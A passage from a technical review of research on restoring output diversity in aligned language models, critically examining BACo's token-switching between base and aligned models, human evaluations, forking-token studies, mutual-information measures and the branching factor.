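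| Average | 0.104 | 0.247 | 0.360 | 29.2% | 9.9% | 40.5% |

BACo has the highest overall Coverage on every dataset, with the largest advantage on NoveltyBench. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality, but that number does not follow from the tables. BACo's average Coverage is 0.142 higher than Nudging's, a relative gain of 54%, and 0.217 higher than the aligned model's.

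The aligned model alone has higher overall Dominance than BACo (39.0% versus 32.7%). The researchers attribute this to the high temperatures in its curve, where it produces long, poor text with many different words. The semantic scores on NoveltyBench and WildChat support this explanation, because BACo leads clearly there when the lexical measures are excluded.

That explanation doesn't work for the stories in Narrative-Discourse. The aligned model leads on semantic Dominance there too, and the base model alone, at 28.1%, is also ahead of BACo. Nudging has slightly higher semantic Coverage than BACo. The paper describes BACo as outperforming all baselines on this dataset, which is true for lexical and overall Coverage but not for semantic Coverage or Dominance.

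BACo did better on two further measures of story structure. One locates five turning points in each story and compares their relative positions. The other has a language model rate emotional intensity at regular intervals and compares the curves. At similar perplexity, BACo's stories differed more from one another than the aligned model's did on both measures. But stories with the same plot can differ in where their turning points fall, and stories with unrelated plots can match, so these measures can't confirm that the plots varied.

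Nudging's Coverage on WildChat is close to BACo's, even though Nudging gives uncertain tokens to the aligned model. This may be because Coverage describes a whole curve, including low values of γ, where Nudging's text comes almost entirely from the base model and the aligned model is used only where the base model is most uncertain. A good Coverage score therefore doesn't show that Nudging's answers are diverse at the γ values its developers recommend (0.3 or 0.4). Nudging also had higher Coverage than BACo on Olmo 2 (0.281 to 0.236), so BACo's advantage on this measure isn't well established.

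### What random switching achieves

The random router, which ignores the text, serves as a control for the others. Coverage on NoveltyBench was:

| Router | Lexical | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.451 |
| Judge model | 0.302 | 0.254 | 0.278 |
| Function words (-FC) | 0.419 | 0.382 | 0.401 |
| Top-1 probability (-P) | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.415 |
| Function words, then top-1 probability (-P-FC) | 0.435 | 0.406 | 0.421 |
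| Punctuation, then entropy (-H-PUNC) | 0.466 | 0.427 | 0.446 |
| Punctuation, then top-1 probability (-P-PUNC) | 0.495 | 0.452 | 0.474 |

Random switching matches the best router when diversity is measured by wording, but its Dominance is zero when diversity is measured by semantic entropy. Wang and colleagues conclude that random switching varies the wording but adds little variation in meaning.

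The table only partly supports this. Random switching raised semantic Coverage from the aligned model's 0.128 to 0.409, slightly above the router that uses top-1 probability alone. It raised lexical Coverage by less. Zero Dominance on semantic entropy means that some other method was always at least as good, but random switching could have been a close second throughout.

The summer-trip example shows how random switching can change meaning. With γ at 0.5, the base model generates the state name in about half of the answers, so ten answers name 3.4 different states on average, compared with 1.4 for the aligned model alone and 4.3 for the base model alone. But the base model also generates half of the words that should not vary.

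Whether -P or random switching has the higher semantic Dominance also depends on which other methods are compared. Among routers only, random switching leads 17.0% to 8.5%. With the baselines included, -P leads 7.7% to 5.9%.

Most of the best router's advantage seems to come from the punctuation rule. Adding it to -P raises overall Coverage from 0.415 to 0.474, enough to pass random switching. A random router with the same punctuation rule would show whether the base model's uncertainty adds anything, but the researchers didn't include one.

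The judge model did worst of all the routers, even though it used the most compute. It still beat the aligned model on its own, and its contradictory prompt may partly explain its poor result.

### Tasks with checkable answers, and repetition in chat

Wang and colleagues also compared BACo with the aligned model on GSM8K's math problems and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can check. BACo's answers were more diverse on both at similar accuracy. On GSM8K, it kept a Pass@10 (the share of problems where at least one of ten solutions is correct) of about 90%.

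Pass@10 is a lenient measure. If all the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model could reach 90% with only 21% of its attempts correct. The diversity scores cover all the solutions, so wrong answers can raise them. The results show that BACo can still solve problems while varying its output, but they don't show that it finds more ways to solve them correctly.

On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with follow-up questions, BACo's Coverage was 0.681, compared with 0.320 for the aligned model. This suggests the benefit isn't limited to single requests.

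The comparison with min-p on Llama-3.1-70B used Artificial Hivemind, a test of how similar a model's answers are when it gets the same open-ended chat request repeatedly. The researchers count a similarity below 0.6 as genuine diversity. With γ at 0.2, 15% of BACo's generations fell below that threshold, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for nucleus sampling.

BACo and min-p had the same average reward, 8.08, but the average doesn't measure how good the unusual answers were. If most answers are excellent and similar, a few poor and dissimilar ones barely change it.

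### The human study

Automatic scores can miss differences that readers notice, so Wang and colleagues also asked four people to compare BACo with the aligned model. The four were undergraduate and graduate students in computer science who knew about language models, though Wang and colleagues call them experts in the paper's main text.

The study used 20 prompts from NoveltyBench and 20 from WildChat, with three answers per method for each prompt. Annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5 for quality. They also chose the more diverse group of three, overall and separately for format and content, and picked the most creative of the six answers.

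| | NoveltyBench: aligned | NoveltyBench: BACo | WildChat: aligned | WildChat: BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| More diverse overall | 21.0% | 79.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| More diverse format | 25.4% | 74.6% | 26.8% | 73.2% |
| More diverse content | 22.9% | 77.1% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Most creative answer | 20.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

BACo's win on quality is surprising because it relies on the aligned model for quality. The settings explain the result. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned both systems to about the same automatic quality score, 5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo. In the pilot, the aligned model scored 7.62 at a temperature of 1. If both scores come from the same reward model, the researchers must have lowered the aligned model's quality considerably, probably by raising its temperature.

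The paper's one full example supports this. In it, a 74-year-old woman in Corfu wants an email inviting her boyfriend in Munich to visit. The aligned model wrote its three answers at a temperature of 1.45, and two of them break down into strings of unrelated words. Annotators scored those two 2.8 and 3.5 on average. The intact answer scored 4.5, while BACo's three answers scored 4.8, 4.3 and 4.3.

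The gibberish could also have affected the diversity results. Annotators had instructions that if a group was too poor for them to judge its diversity, they should choose the other group as more diverse. Some of BACo's wins on diversity may therefore reflect better quality instead.

A user who wants more variety from an aligned model can raise its temperature or add a base model, and the study's annotators preferred the results of adding a base model. But the study doesn't show that BACo's answers are as good as those of an aligned model at its normal temperature, which are what most users would be giving up.

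The human ratings also cast doubt on the automatic quality scores. On NoveltyBench, two systems with nearly equal automatic scores differed by 1.21 points when people rated them, and the annotators agreed closely on quality, with a correlation of 0.82. If the automatic scores are too high for high-temperature text, the aligned model's Coverage and Dominance are too high as well.

The result for content on WildChat is weak. Four annotators judging 20 prompts could give at most 80 judgements, and a 58.4% share of 80 could easily arise by chance. The annotators' agreement about diversity was only fair (Fleiss' κ of 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). BACo's lead in format was much larger, so on realistic requests the annotators saw clearer differences in presentation than in ideas. The researchers also favoured prompts with short answers and left out the stories because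 they were too long to compare.

### An independent test on stories

*Beyond Surface Alignment* presents the same BACo experiments again, so it isn't a replication. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) came closest to one in *CreativeInstruct*, where they ran BACo with its best router on Narrative-Discourse, using four newer pairs of models. Each table cell gives BACo's score, followed by the score of the aligned model alone.

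| Models | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Difference in story structure | Relevance, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255, 0.309 | 3.50, 2.91 | 0.374, 0.366 | 3.41, 3.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.348, 0.290 | 3.20, 2.68 | 0.476, 0.442 | 3.82, 4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.259, 0.250 | 2.57, 2.36 | 0.370, 0.416 | 4.69, 4.91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.265, 0.399 | 2.97, 3.26 | 0.395, 0.453 | 3.68, 3.36 |

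For the structure score, GPT-5-mini represents each story as a graph of characters, places and events, with their names replaced by labels. It then estimates what fraction of one story's graph would have to change to match another's. This comes closer to comparing plots than comparing the positions of turning points does.

BACo was more diverse on all three diversity measures only for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B it was less diverse on all three, and for the other two pairs the results were mixed. Its answers were less relevant to the prompt in three of the four pairs, but a separate model trained to judge writing quality rated them higher in three of the four.

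Sahu and colleagues also counted how often names recur. In stories from Llama-3.1-8B, 17.9% of the proper nouns in a group of BACo answers were unique, compared with 18.1% for the aligned model. Character and place names are free choices that an uncertain base model should vary, so the lack of improvement is a bad sign for the method on this task.

These results come from single settings, so another threshold might have given BACo a better trade-off. The researchers were also using BACo as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. Their method fine-tunes aligned models on BACo's output, with markers around the passages from the base model. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the Vendi score to 4.75 and the share of unique names to 37.1%, without a second model at generation time. Despite these caveats, BACo's mixed results agree with its original trials, where stories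 were its weakest task.

### Counting only acceptable answers

BACo's trials score diversity over a whole group of answers and then average the answers' quality, which can hide which answers supply the diversity. For example, one group of ten might contain seven excellent descriptions of Maine and three unrelated fragments, while another recommends four different states in ten decent answers. Both groups contain four distinct meanings and could have the same average quality, but only the second gives the user a choice of destinations.

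Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, avoid this problem by counting only acceptable answers. Their measure is called *effective semantic diversity*:

D = (number of different meanings among valid answers) / (number of answers)

The Maine group scores 0.1 and the group with four states scores 0.4. On "Name one reputed job", BACo's first ten answers would score 0.8 and the aligned model's ten 0.2, but that prompt was chosen as an illustration.

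The researchers applied the measure to 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave identical results on all of those inputs, so no language model had to judge quality or meaning. Stories can't be checked this way, so for 100 story prompts a language model rated the quality of the stories and the similarity between pairs.

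The choice of measure reversed the ranking of base and aligned models. When Shypula and colleagues measured diversity without regard to quality, preference-tuned models were much less diverse than base models on both tasks. When they accounted for quality, the preference-tuned models were more diverse, because many of the base models' outputs were unusable. The difference was more than one standard deviation on each task.

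Alignment can still reduce diversity. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models with only supervised fine-tuning. Their overall diversity was higher because they produced many more valid programs.

Effective semantic diversity would be an especially good test of switching. BACo should score higher than both of its models if the aligned model's words turn the base model's varied choices into usable answers, but its score should fall if the extra variety comes mostly from fragments and advertisements. BACo's published trials don't include this measure or the quality-weighted count that NoveltyBench already provides.

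The later paper *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter, measuring diversity only among answers whose quality exceeds 95% of the average for ordinary sampling on the same prompt. In its method, a language model lists the options for each decision in an answer, such as a story's setting, and a random number generator picks one. On open-ended chat, with 256 answers per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, this produced 7.1 times the filtered diversity of ordinary sampling.

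Geng and colleagues also found that asking for a list of different answers often worked better than more elaborate methods. BACo's trials included a related baseline, in which the aligned model writes ten answers one after another in the same conversation. Its Dominance on NoveltyBench was only 1.1%, but the researchers tested it at a single setting, which limits how much of the frontier it could supply. Geng and colleagues didn't test token-level switching, so it is unclear whether adding a base model gives more usable variety than asking the aligned model for it directly.

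## Which uncertain tokens change the meaning

A base model suggesting a trip may be as uncertain about whether to open with "Sure" or "Certainly" as it is about whether to recommend Maine or Utah. Changing the state changes the trip in a way that changing the opening word probably doesn't. Both positions can have the same top-1 probability and entropy, so researchers tell them apart by inserting each candidate token, letting the model finish, and comparing the finished answers.

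### Replacing one token at a time

A *forking token* is one whose replacement by a plausible alternative substantially changes what the rest of the text says. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, searched for such tokens in five steps:

1. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the program lists the tokens with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten.
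3. It keeps the text before that position, inserts each listed token in turn, and samples 30 continuations.
4. A second language model extracts the final answer from every continuation.
5. The program combines the results into a distribution of final answers for that position.

If c is the text before position t, and o(t, w) is the distribution of final answers after token w, the combined distribution is

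o(t) = Σ P(w | c) · o(t, w), summed over the listed tokens w

This distribution should usually change little from one position to the next. A sudden jump means the token at that position helped decide the outcome. The researchers used a statistical model to detect jumps, and accepted them only if the data favoured at least one jump over none by more than nine to one.

They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, usually with 30 questions each. Analysing a single answer took about a million tokens. In one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome for the first 33 tokens. The model then wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. If it had written "Robin", the distribution of final answers would have been completely different.

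Some forks were much less obvious. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the next token was an open parenthesis and $504 if it was "by". Bigelow and colleagues also list space characters among the unexpected forks, so even a token with no subject matter can affect the final answer.

| Task | Answers with at least one jump | Average chance of avoiding every fork |
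|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip | 0% | 20% |
| Last letters | 63% | 30% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% | 33% |
| GSM8K | 27% | 18% |
| MMLU | 43% | 13% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% | 26% |
| Short stories | 7% | 27% |

The last column covers tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each position, the program adds up the probabilities of the alternatives that would shift the final answers by a large amount. With two possible answers, the shift has to be at least 42 percentage points. If this total is h(t), the chance of sampling a whole answer without drawing any such token is

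S = Π (1 − h(t))

The paper instead prints one minus the product of the h(t), but that quantity would rise with the length of the answer, whereas the reported values fall. Small risks accumulate quickly under the standard formula. A 1% risk at each of 150 positions leaves only a 22% chance of avoiding them all. Coin Flip can therefore have a low S without any jumps. The outcome stayed steady along the answer that GPT-3.5 wrote, but unlikely alternative tokens along the way would have led to different outcomes.

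Of these tasks, writing stories is the most similar to the requests for which people want diversity, and only about two of the 30 stories (7%) had a jump. But the model had to finish each story with one of two given endings, and the analysis recorded only which ending it chose. Two stories with different heroes and settings counted as the same outcome if they ended the same way, so the 7% is weak evidence of how often one token changes a plot.

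### Real forks and sampling noise

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate. If half of all possible continuations lead to a particular answer, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. The 2024 formula can make the estimate noisier. It weights each sampled continuation by its probability, even though more likely continuations are already sampled more often, so a few of the 30 can dominate the result.

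Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the movement was noise. They tested two 8B models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek reasoning model, on 100 multiple-choice questions. They sampled 200 continuations per candidate token, and 1,000 for two questions. With that many samples, the distribution of final answers became smooth except for sharp changes at a few points. The differences between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the sample size, as expected from sampling alone.

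Most tokens therefore barely change the outcome. The 2024 paper described GPT-3.5's behaviour as much more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest, but some of that chaos was probably noise.

The same regularity makes it possible to use fewer continuations. The program first finds the jumps and splits the answer into segments between them. Within each segment, it pools results from neighbouring positions, giving the nearest ones the most weight. When the researchers tested every fourth token of Llama's answers, 30 continuations with pooling were as accurate as about 100 without it, and five were as accurate as 25.

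Pooling saves the most effort away from forks, and at the largest forks it was slightly less accurate than the raw counts. With 30 continuations per token, testing every sixteenth token instead of every fourth raised the error near forks from 0.067 to 0.159, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the program could miss the fork altogether. Anyone labelling positions to train a diversity router would have to search closely around the likely forks. They would also need to check that the method works on open-ended requests, since every answer in this study was classed as A, B, C, D or "other".

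### High entropy as a definition

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, use "forking token" differently, to mean any token written at a position of high entropy, so they can find forks without sampling continuations. They had Qwen3-8B reason through competition mathematics problems and recorded the entropy at more than a million positions. It was below 0.01 at 50.64% of them and above 0.672 at only 20%, and they used 0.672 as their threshold. Assuming natural logarithms, that entropy is equivalent to a choice among 1.96 equally likely tokens, so a position qualifies if the model is at least about as uncertain as it would be between two.

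The tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "wait", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

To test whether the high-entropy positions matter, the researchers changed the temperature there and left it at 1 elsewhere, then did the reverse. Lowering the temperature reduced accuracy much more at the high-entropy positions than at the others. Raising it also worked much better at the high-entropy positions, and raising it elsewhere could produce nonsense. Variation is evidently more useful at uncertain positions as a group, but the experiment changed all of them together, so it can't show whether any particular one led to a different answer.

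The 2024 definition depends instead on whether the possible continuations lead to different outcomes. A position can easily have high entropy without meeting that condition, and several researchers have tried to find out how often this happens.

### How many uncertain tokens are forks

The lowest estimate comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. They distinguished planning ("let's try a different approach") from carrying out a plan (adding 5 to both sides of an equation). To find planning phrases automatically, they collected three- to five-word sequences from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. A token counted as planning if it was part of one of these phrases.

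More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The researchers conclude that many of the rest change the phrasing or calculation but not the approach.

That figure probably underestimates how common forks are. The researchers never replaced a token to see what happened, and a token can decide the answer without being part of a plan. In one of the GPT-3.5 examples, the answer to a physics question depended on whether the model wrote 9 or 8 as the first digit of an acceleration. Their method would count that digit as part of the calculation.

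Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, tested uncertain tokens by replacing them. Their models had to decide whether two numbers in a company's reports referred to the same fact. The program picked the positions with the highest entropy, inserted alternative tokens, and generated several continuations from each alternative. A position counted as a fork if, for at least one alternative, the share of continuations with a different final answer exceeded a threshold. R2R labels path-changing tokens using a similar test that stops at the end of the sentence.

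The test is meant to reject choices between near-synonyms. A model may split its probability between "company" and "company's", which gives the position high entropy, but either token leads to the same verdict on the two numbers. A choice between "2024" and "2023" can pass because it changes which year the model assigns to a number.

The test can pass a position where the token has no effect, because it compares the new answers with the original one but never reruns the original token. Suppose 60% of continuations conclude that the numbers match, whichever token is at that position. If the original answer was that they match, 40% of the new answers will differ from it, and the position may pass. The 2024 method avoids this problem by comparing the continuations of one token with those of another.

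*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that entropy is still a good starting point. Its decoding method splits an answer into branches at high-entropy tokens. Because a model can be uncertain about words like "the" and "it" for purely grammatical reasons, the method also requires the token to draw strongly on an earlier part of the text, as measured by the model's attention. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found a correct answer within 20 attempts 83.4% of the time with this method and 80.6% with ordinary sampling. Branching at random positions did significantly worse than branching at uncertain ones. However, the 14B model did worse with branching than with ordinary sampling on the same problems, at 85.6% against 88.4%.

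The other study found a much higher share of forks. In *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order. They generated answers to 100 prompts from each of several mathematics and programming datasets, and took the 1% of positions with the highest entropy as candidate forks. At each candidate, they inserted the model's five most likely tokens in turn and had the model complete the text deterministically. The share of candidates that led to at least two well-formed outcomes with different meanings ranged from 44% on GSM8K to 79% on harder mathematics problems.

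These percentages don't contradict the figure of less than 10%, because the diffusion study looked only at the most uncertain 1% of positions, rather than 30%, and counted any change in the outcome, rather than whether a token belonged to a planning phrase. Its test was also lenient, because a position passed if any of the five tokens changed the result, even one the model would almost never have chosen, and a different wrong answer counted as a change. The results suggest that extreme uncertainty often marks a position where the choice of token changes the outcome, and that moderate uncertainty is much weaker evidence of this. But on GSM8K, at more than half of even the most uncertain positions, none of the five tokens changed the outcome.

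### A test for a harmless handoff

A router needs to know how much a choice of token matters, and a yes-or-no label can't express that. Olausson and colleagues give a definition that leads towards a measure. Write X for the token at a position and M for the meaning of the finished answer. The position is a fork if the meaning almost determines the token, H(X | M) ≤ ε, and the token almost determines the meaning, H(M | X) ≤ δ. It follows that

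H(X) − ε ≤ H(M) ≤ H(X) + δ

At such a position, the entropy of the token is close to the entropy of the meaning, so uncertainty measures diversity. "Sure" and "Certainly" fail the first condition, because a reader who knows only that the answer recommends Maine can't tell which word opened it. The second condition is too strict for a router. The choice between "beach" and "mountains" matters, even though an answer could still name dozens of places after "a week at the beach".

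*Mutual information*, a standard quantity in information theory, drops these two limits and measures how much the token reveals about the meaning:

I(X; M) = H(M) − H(M | X)

The first term is the uncertainty about the meaning before the token is known, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits, where 1 bit (0.69 nats) is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. To estimate the result, a program would insert each plausible token, let the combined system finish the answer many times, and cluster the answers as for semantic entropy. It would weight each token in proportion to the base model's probability for it.

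Suppose that the base model has two equally likely tokens at each of three positions:

| Tokens | What follows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" or "Certainly" | The same mix of destinations after both | 0 bits |
| "beach" or "mountains" | No meaning occurs after both | 1 bit |
| Opening A or opening B | Maine or Utah, with odds of 90/10 after A and 50/50 after B | 0.15 bits |

For the third position, the overall odds are 70/30, which gives an entropy of 0.88 bits. The entropy is 0.47 bits after A and 1 bit after B. The average of these two is 0.73 bits, which is 0.15 bits less than the overall entropy.

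Switching to the aligned model at the first position is harmless, because the odds of each destination are the same whichever word comes first. Switching at the second position removes half of the possible trips if the aligned model always writes "beach" there.

The value of 0.15 bits at the third position is an average over the two openings. The entropy of the destination falls from 0.88 bits to 0.47, a loss of 0.41, if the aligned model always writes A, but rises to 1 bit if it always writes B. A small value therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss, and the base model's tokens all lead to the same distribution of destinations only if the value is zero.

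A token's mutual information with the meaning can't exceed the token's entropy. At over half of the positions in Qwen3-8B's reasoning, the entropy was below 0.01 nats, so the token could carry at most 0.014 bits of information about the meaning. Low entropy can therefore rule a position out. Entropy is much less useful for finding positions where the token does change the meaning, since it is exactly 1 bit at all three positions in the table.

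Chance differences between samples always add a little to the test's estimate of information. With 30 continuations after each of two harmless tokens, the estimate will average about 0.01 bits if there are two common destinations, but about 0.1 bits if there are ten, which is nearly as large as the value for the third position. A program can correct for this by shuffling the answers between the two tokens, recalculating, and subtracting the result from the original estimate.

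The second problem is that the calculation also counts an advertisement as a meaning, so it should cover only acceptable answers, as effective semantic diversity does.

### What the switching rules miss

Nudging and BACo-P would treat the three positions in the table alike, because the top-1 probability is 0.5 at each. With γ at 0.6, all three count as uncertain. Nudging uses the aligned model for them, which does no harm at "Sure" but can lose a whole bit of diversity at "beach". BACo-P uses the base model, which preserves the choice of trip. At "Sure", however, using the base model only varies the opening word and slightly risks lower quality.

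With γ at 0.4, all three positions count as confident, so Nudging now leaves the choice between beach and mountains to the base model, while BACo-P gives it to the aligned model. If only two tokens share the probability, the more likely one has at least 0.5, so at this threshold BACo-P can return a choice to the base model only when the probability is spread over at least three tokens.

A router that uses a probability threshold can miss a token that changes the answer. In the physics question, GPT-3.5 gave the digit 9 a probability of 54% and the digit 8 29%. A router with γ at 0.4 would have classed the position as confident, although the digit decided the final answer. An entropy router can do better. With its threshold at 0.672 nats, BACo-H would give an even two-way choice to the base model, since the entropy of that choice is 0.69 nats. But it would also do this for an even choice between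 "Sure" and "Certainly", which hardly affects the meaning.

Routers that choose a model by token type don't need thresholds, but token type doesn't reliably identify the tokens that change the meaning. BACo-PUNC would have the aligned model generate the parenthesis that changed the answer about electricity. BACo-FC would do the same with function words, some of which affect the whole story.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a short love story about a nurse and supplied the opening "At the altar, the nurse and". The opening continued with either "his partner" or "her partner". Three language models judged 201 stories from each version. The average score for a female nurse was 0.12 after "his" and 0.99 after "her". The score for a same-sex couple fell from 0.20 to 0.01, although neither word specifies the partner's gender.

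If the two pronouns were equally likely, and the scores are read as probabilities, the choice between them would carry about 0.70 bits of information about the nurse's gender. But Claude would rarely choose "his", since the score for a female nurse was already 0.92 when the opening stopped before the pronoun. If an aligned model with the same tendency chose the function words, it would write "her" in nearly every story.

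Word type alone doesn't show whether a token changes the meaning. Function words can be decisive, and replacing the content word "company" with "company's" changed nothing. The most common forks also depend on training. Pang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on the same task in different ways. In a copy that learned first from worked explanations and then from rewards, the most common forks included "different", "not" and "annual", which relate directly to comparing two numbers. In a copy trained with rewards alone, they included "but", "if" and "because". A list of word types based on the first copy would have missed many of the second copy's forks.

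The same word can change a story's meaning at one point and not at another. In a story about a nurse, "his" affects the whole story if the nurse's gender is still open. Once the story has introduced the nurse as a man named Marcus, "his" is close to certain and changes almost nothing.

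## Whether the loss of diversity sits in a few tokens

Alignment changes the top-ranked token at a minority of positions, and some tokens decide what the rest of an answer is about. It is tempting to conclude that a few tokens, perhaps openings such as "Sure", account for most of the lost diversity. A router could then restore it by handing over only those tokens. But this argument combines three claims that need separate evidence:

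- Alignment changes which token ranks first at only a small share of positions.
- A few aligned-style tokens at the start of an answer lead the model onto a narrow path.
- Changing a few tokens would restore most of the lost diversity of meaning.

Lin and colleagues' rank counts support the claim about rankings, at least for older chat models. The claim about restoration doesn't follow from it, as two invented cases show. In the first, the summer trip, the only free choice is the state. In the second, a story has 20 plot details with two options each. For each detail, the base model gives the options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the aligned model gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

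| | Summer trip | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Free choices where the top-ranked token changes | 0 of 1 | 0 of 20 |
| Base model's entropy over the free choices (nats) | 1.54 | 13.5 |
| Aligned model's entropy over the free choices (nats) | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| Share of the loss restored by handing over one token | 100% | 5% |

Alignment changes no token rankings in either example, but letting the base model choose one token restores all the diversity in the trip and almost none in the story. Switching a few tokens could also restore diversity even if alignment changed many rankings. Alignment might change every stylistic word in the travel answers, and letting the base model choose only the state would still bring back the variety of destinations.

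### The branching factor

The claim about openings draws most of its support from Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, a paper they have since revised. They treat generation as a path through a tree in which every possible next token starts a branch. The *branching factor* is the effective number of branches per step:

B = exp(H(Y₁, …, Y_N | x) / N)

H is the total entropy of an N-token answer to the prompt x. A tree with B equally likely branches at each of N steps has B^N equally likely endpoints, so the formula gives the value of B for which the tree's entropy equals H.

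Yang and colleagues estimated this from 50 sampled answers per prompt, at a temperature of 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. For long answers, they replaced the entropy at each step with the negative log-probability of the sampled token, which takes less memory and gives nearly the same average over many tokens. The estimates tend to be too low because a limited sample misses rare continuations. This bias should affect the ratio between two related models' estimates less than the estimates themselves.

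The experiments compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, up to 70B, on five tasks: answering MMLU exam questions, writing without using banned words, writing news, writing stories based on short plots, and continuing strings of random tokens. The base model's branching factor was typically two to five times the aligned model's. At the start of an answer, it could be ten times as large, at about 12 compared with 1.2. An appendix gives the same two figures as averages, so it is unclear how much of an answer they describe. The pattern also held for Qwen3-4B and, less strongly, for Olmo 2.

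The gap was much smaller on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, with worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6. The 70B Llama 3 models scored 1.31 before alignment and 1.28 after it, and the 8B models scored 1.35 and 1.31. Even the small 8B difference compounds over 100 tokens to give the base model about 20 times as many effective texts, though many of these may be paraphrases of one another.

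An average over tokens can't show whether the choices are concentrated in a few of them. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented models that write two tokens each. One has two equally likely options at each step, while the other has four equally likely options at the first step and one at the second. Both can write four equally likely texts and so have a branching factor of 2, but the second model's first token determines the whole text.

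The same problem affects comparisons of switching methods. In the invented 100-token answer used earlier, the base model's 35.2 nats correspond to a branching factor of 1.42. Nudging lowers it to 1.25 and BACo to 1.28. The two methods appear to reduce diversity by almost the same amount, although only BACo preserves the base model's choices at the uncertain positions.

Like entropy, the branching factor also ignores meaning, so a choice between near-synonyms can count as much as a choice between destinations. Yang and colleagues found that its correlation with distinct-n, a measure of lexical diversity, was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task. They leave the link with semantic diversity to future work, so a fall in the branching factor from 12 to 1.2 doesn't show that a reader would get a tenth as many ideas.

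### Giving a base model an aligned opening

Plotting the branching factor by position gives more information than averaging it. In most cases, the branching factor fell as the answer grew, which could mean that the opening commits the model to a narrow range of continuations. However, it also fell when the models continued random strings, which have no polite opening and no subject.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested whether alignment causes the decline. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's own text with random tokens and let the model continue. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped at the replacement and then generally fell again. They conclude that a model's output distribution tends to narrow as the model conditions on more of its own output, and that alignment makes the distribution narrower to begin with and the early fall in branching factor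 steeper.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of aligned-style words by running Nudging with Llama-3-70B as the base model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the source of inserted words. The prompts came from MMLU and from Lin and colleagues' open-ended collection. Most insertions occurred early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped, faster on the open-ended prompts than on MMLU. Yang and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that alignment mostly steers a model towards stylistic tokens such as "Sure", which lead to narrow paths that the base model already contained.

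The hypothesis is plausible, but this experiment tests it only weakly. In the 100-token example, Nudging lowers the average branching factor only because the aligned model writes the ten most uncertain tokens. The base model's distributions at the other 90 positions are exactly as broad as before. A lower average therefore doesn't show that the inserted words narrowed what followed. Testing that requires comparing the later positions with the same positions after a different opening.

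Some of the narrowing may also be harmless. After "Sure," the base model is less likely to write an advertisement, which lowers the branching factor, but its answers may still recommend just as many different states.

Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment is more direct evidence that an aligned-style opening can narrow meaning, though the effect was far stronger for time than for language.

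Yang and colleagues also report that branching late in an answer hurts performance. They kept MMLU answers from an 8B reasoning model up to the 25th or 200th token and sampled new continuations. Performance dropped in both cases, more sharply at the 200th token. They interpret this as the model committing to a path.

If a program keeps the start of an ordinary sampled answer and has the same model finish it again, the new answer has the same distribution as any other sampled answer, so average accuracy can't fall. A majority vote over several continuations can still do worse, because they all contain any mistake in the shared text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* describes a similar experiment scored by majority vote, in which early branching did better than late branching. If the same scoring explains the drop here, the experiment shows that the first 25 to 200 tokens determine much of the answer.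 It gives little evidence about the effect of "Sure", because those tokens also include the first steps of the reasoning.

### Swapping tokens in both directions

Exchanging a few tokens between two models is a more direct way to test how much those tokens matter. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba did this with Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. One was trained with SimpleRL, a cautious recipe, and the other with DAPO, which allows larger changes.

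The team compared the models at each position by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence of each distribution from their midpoint:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

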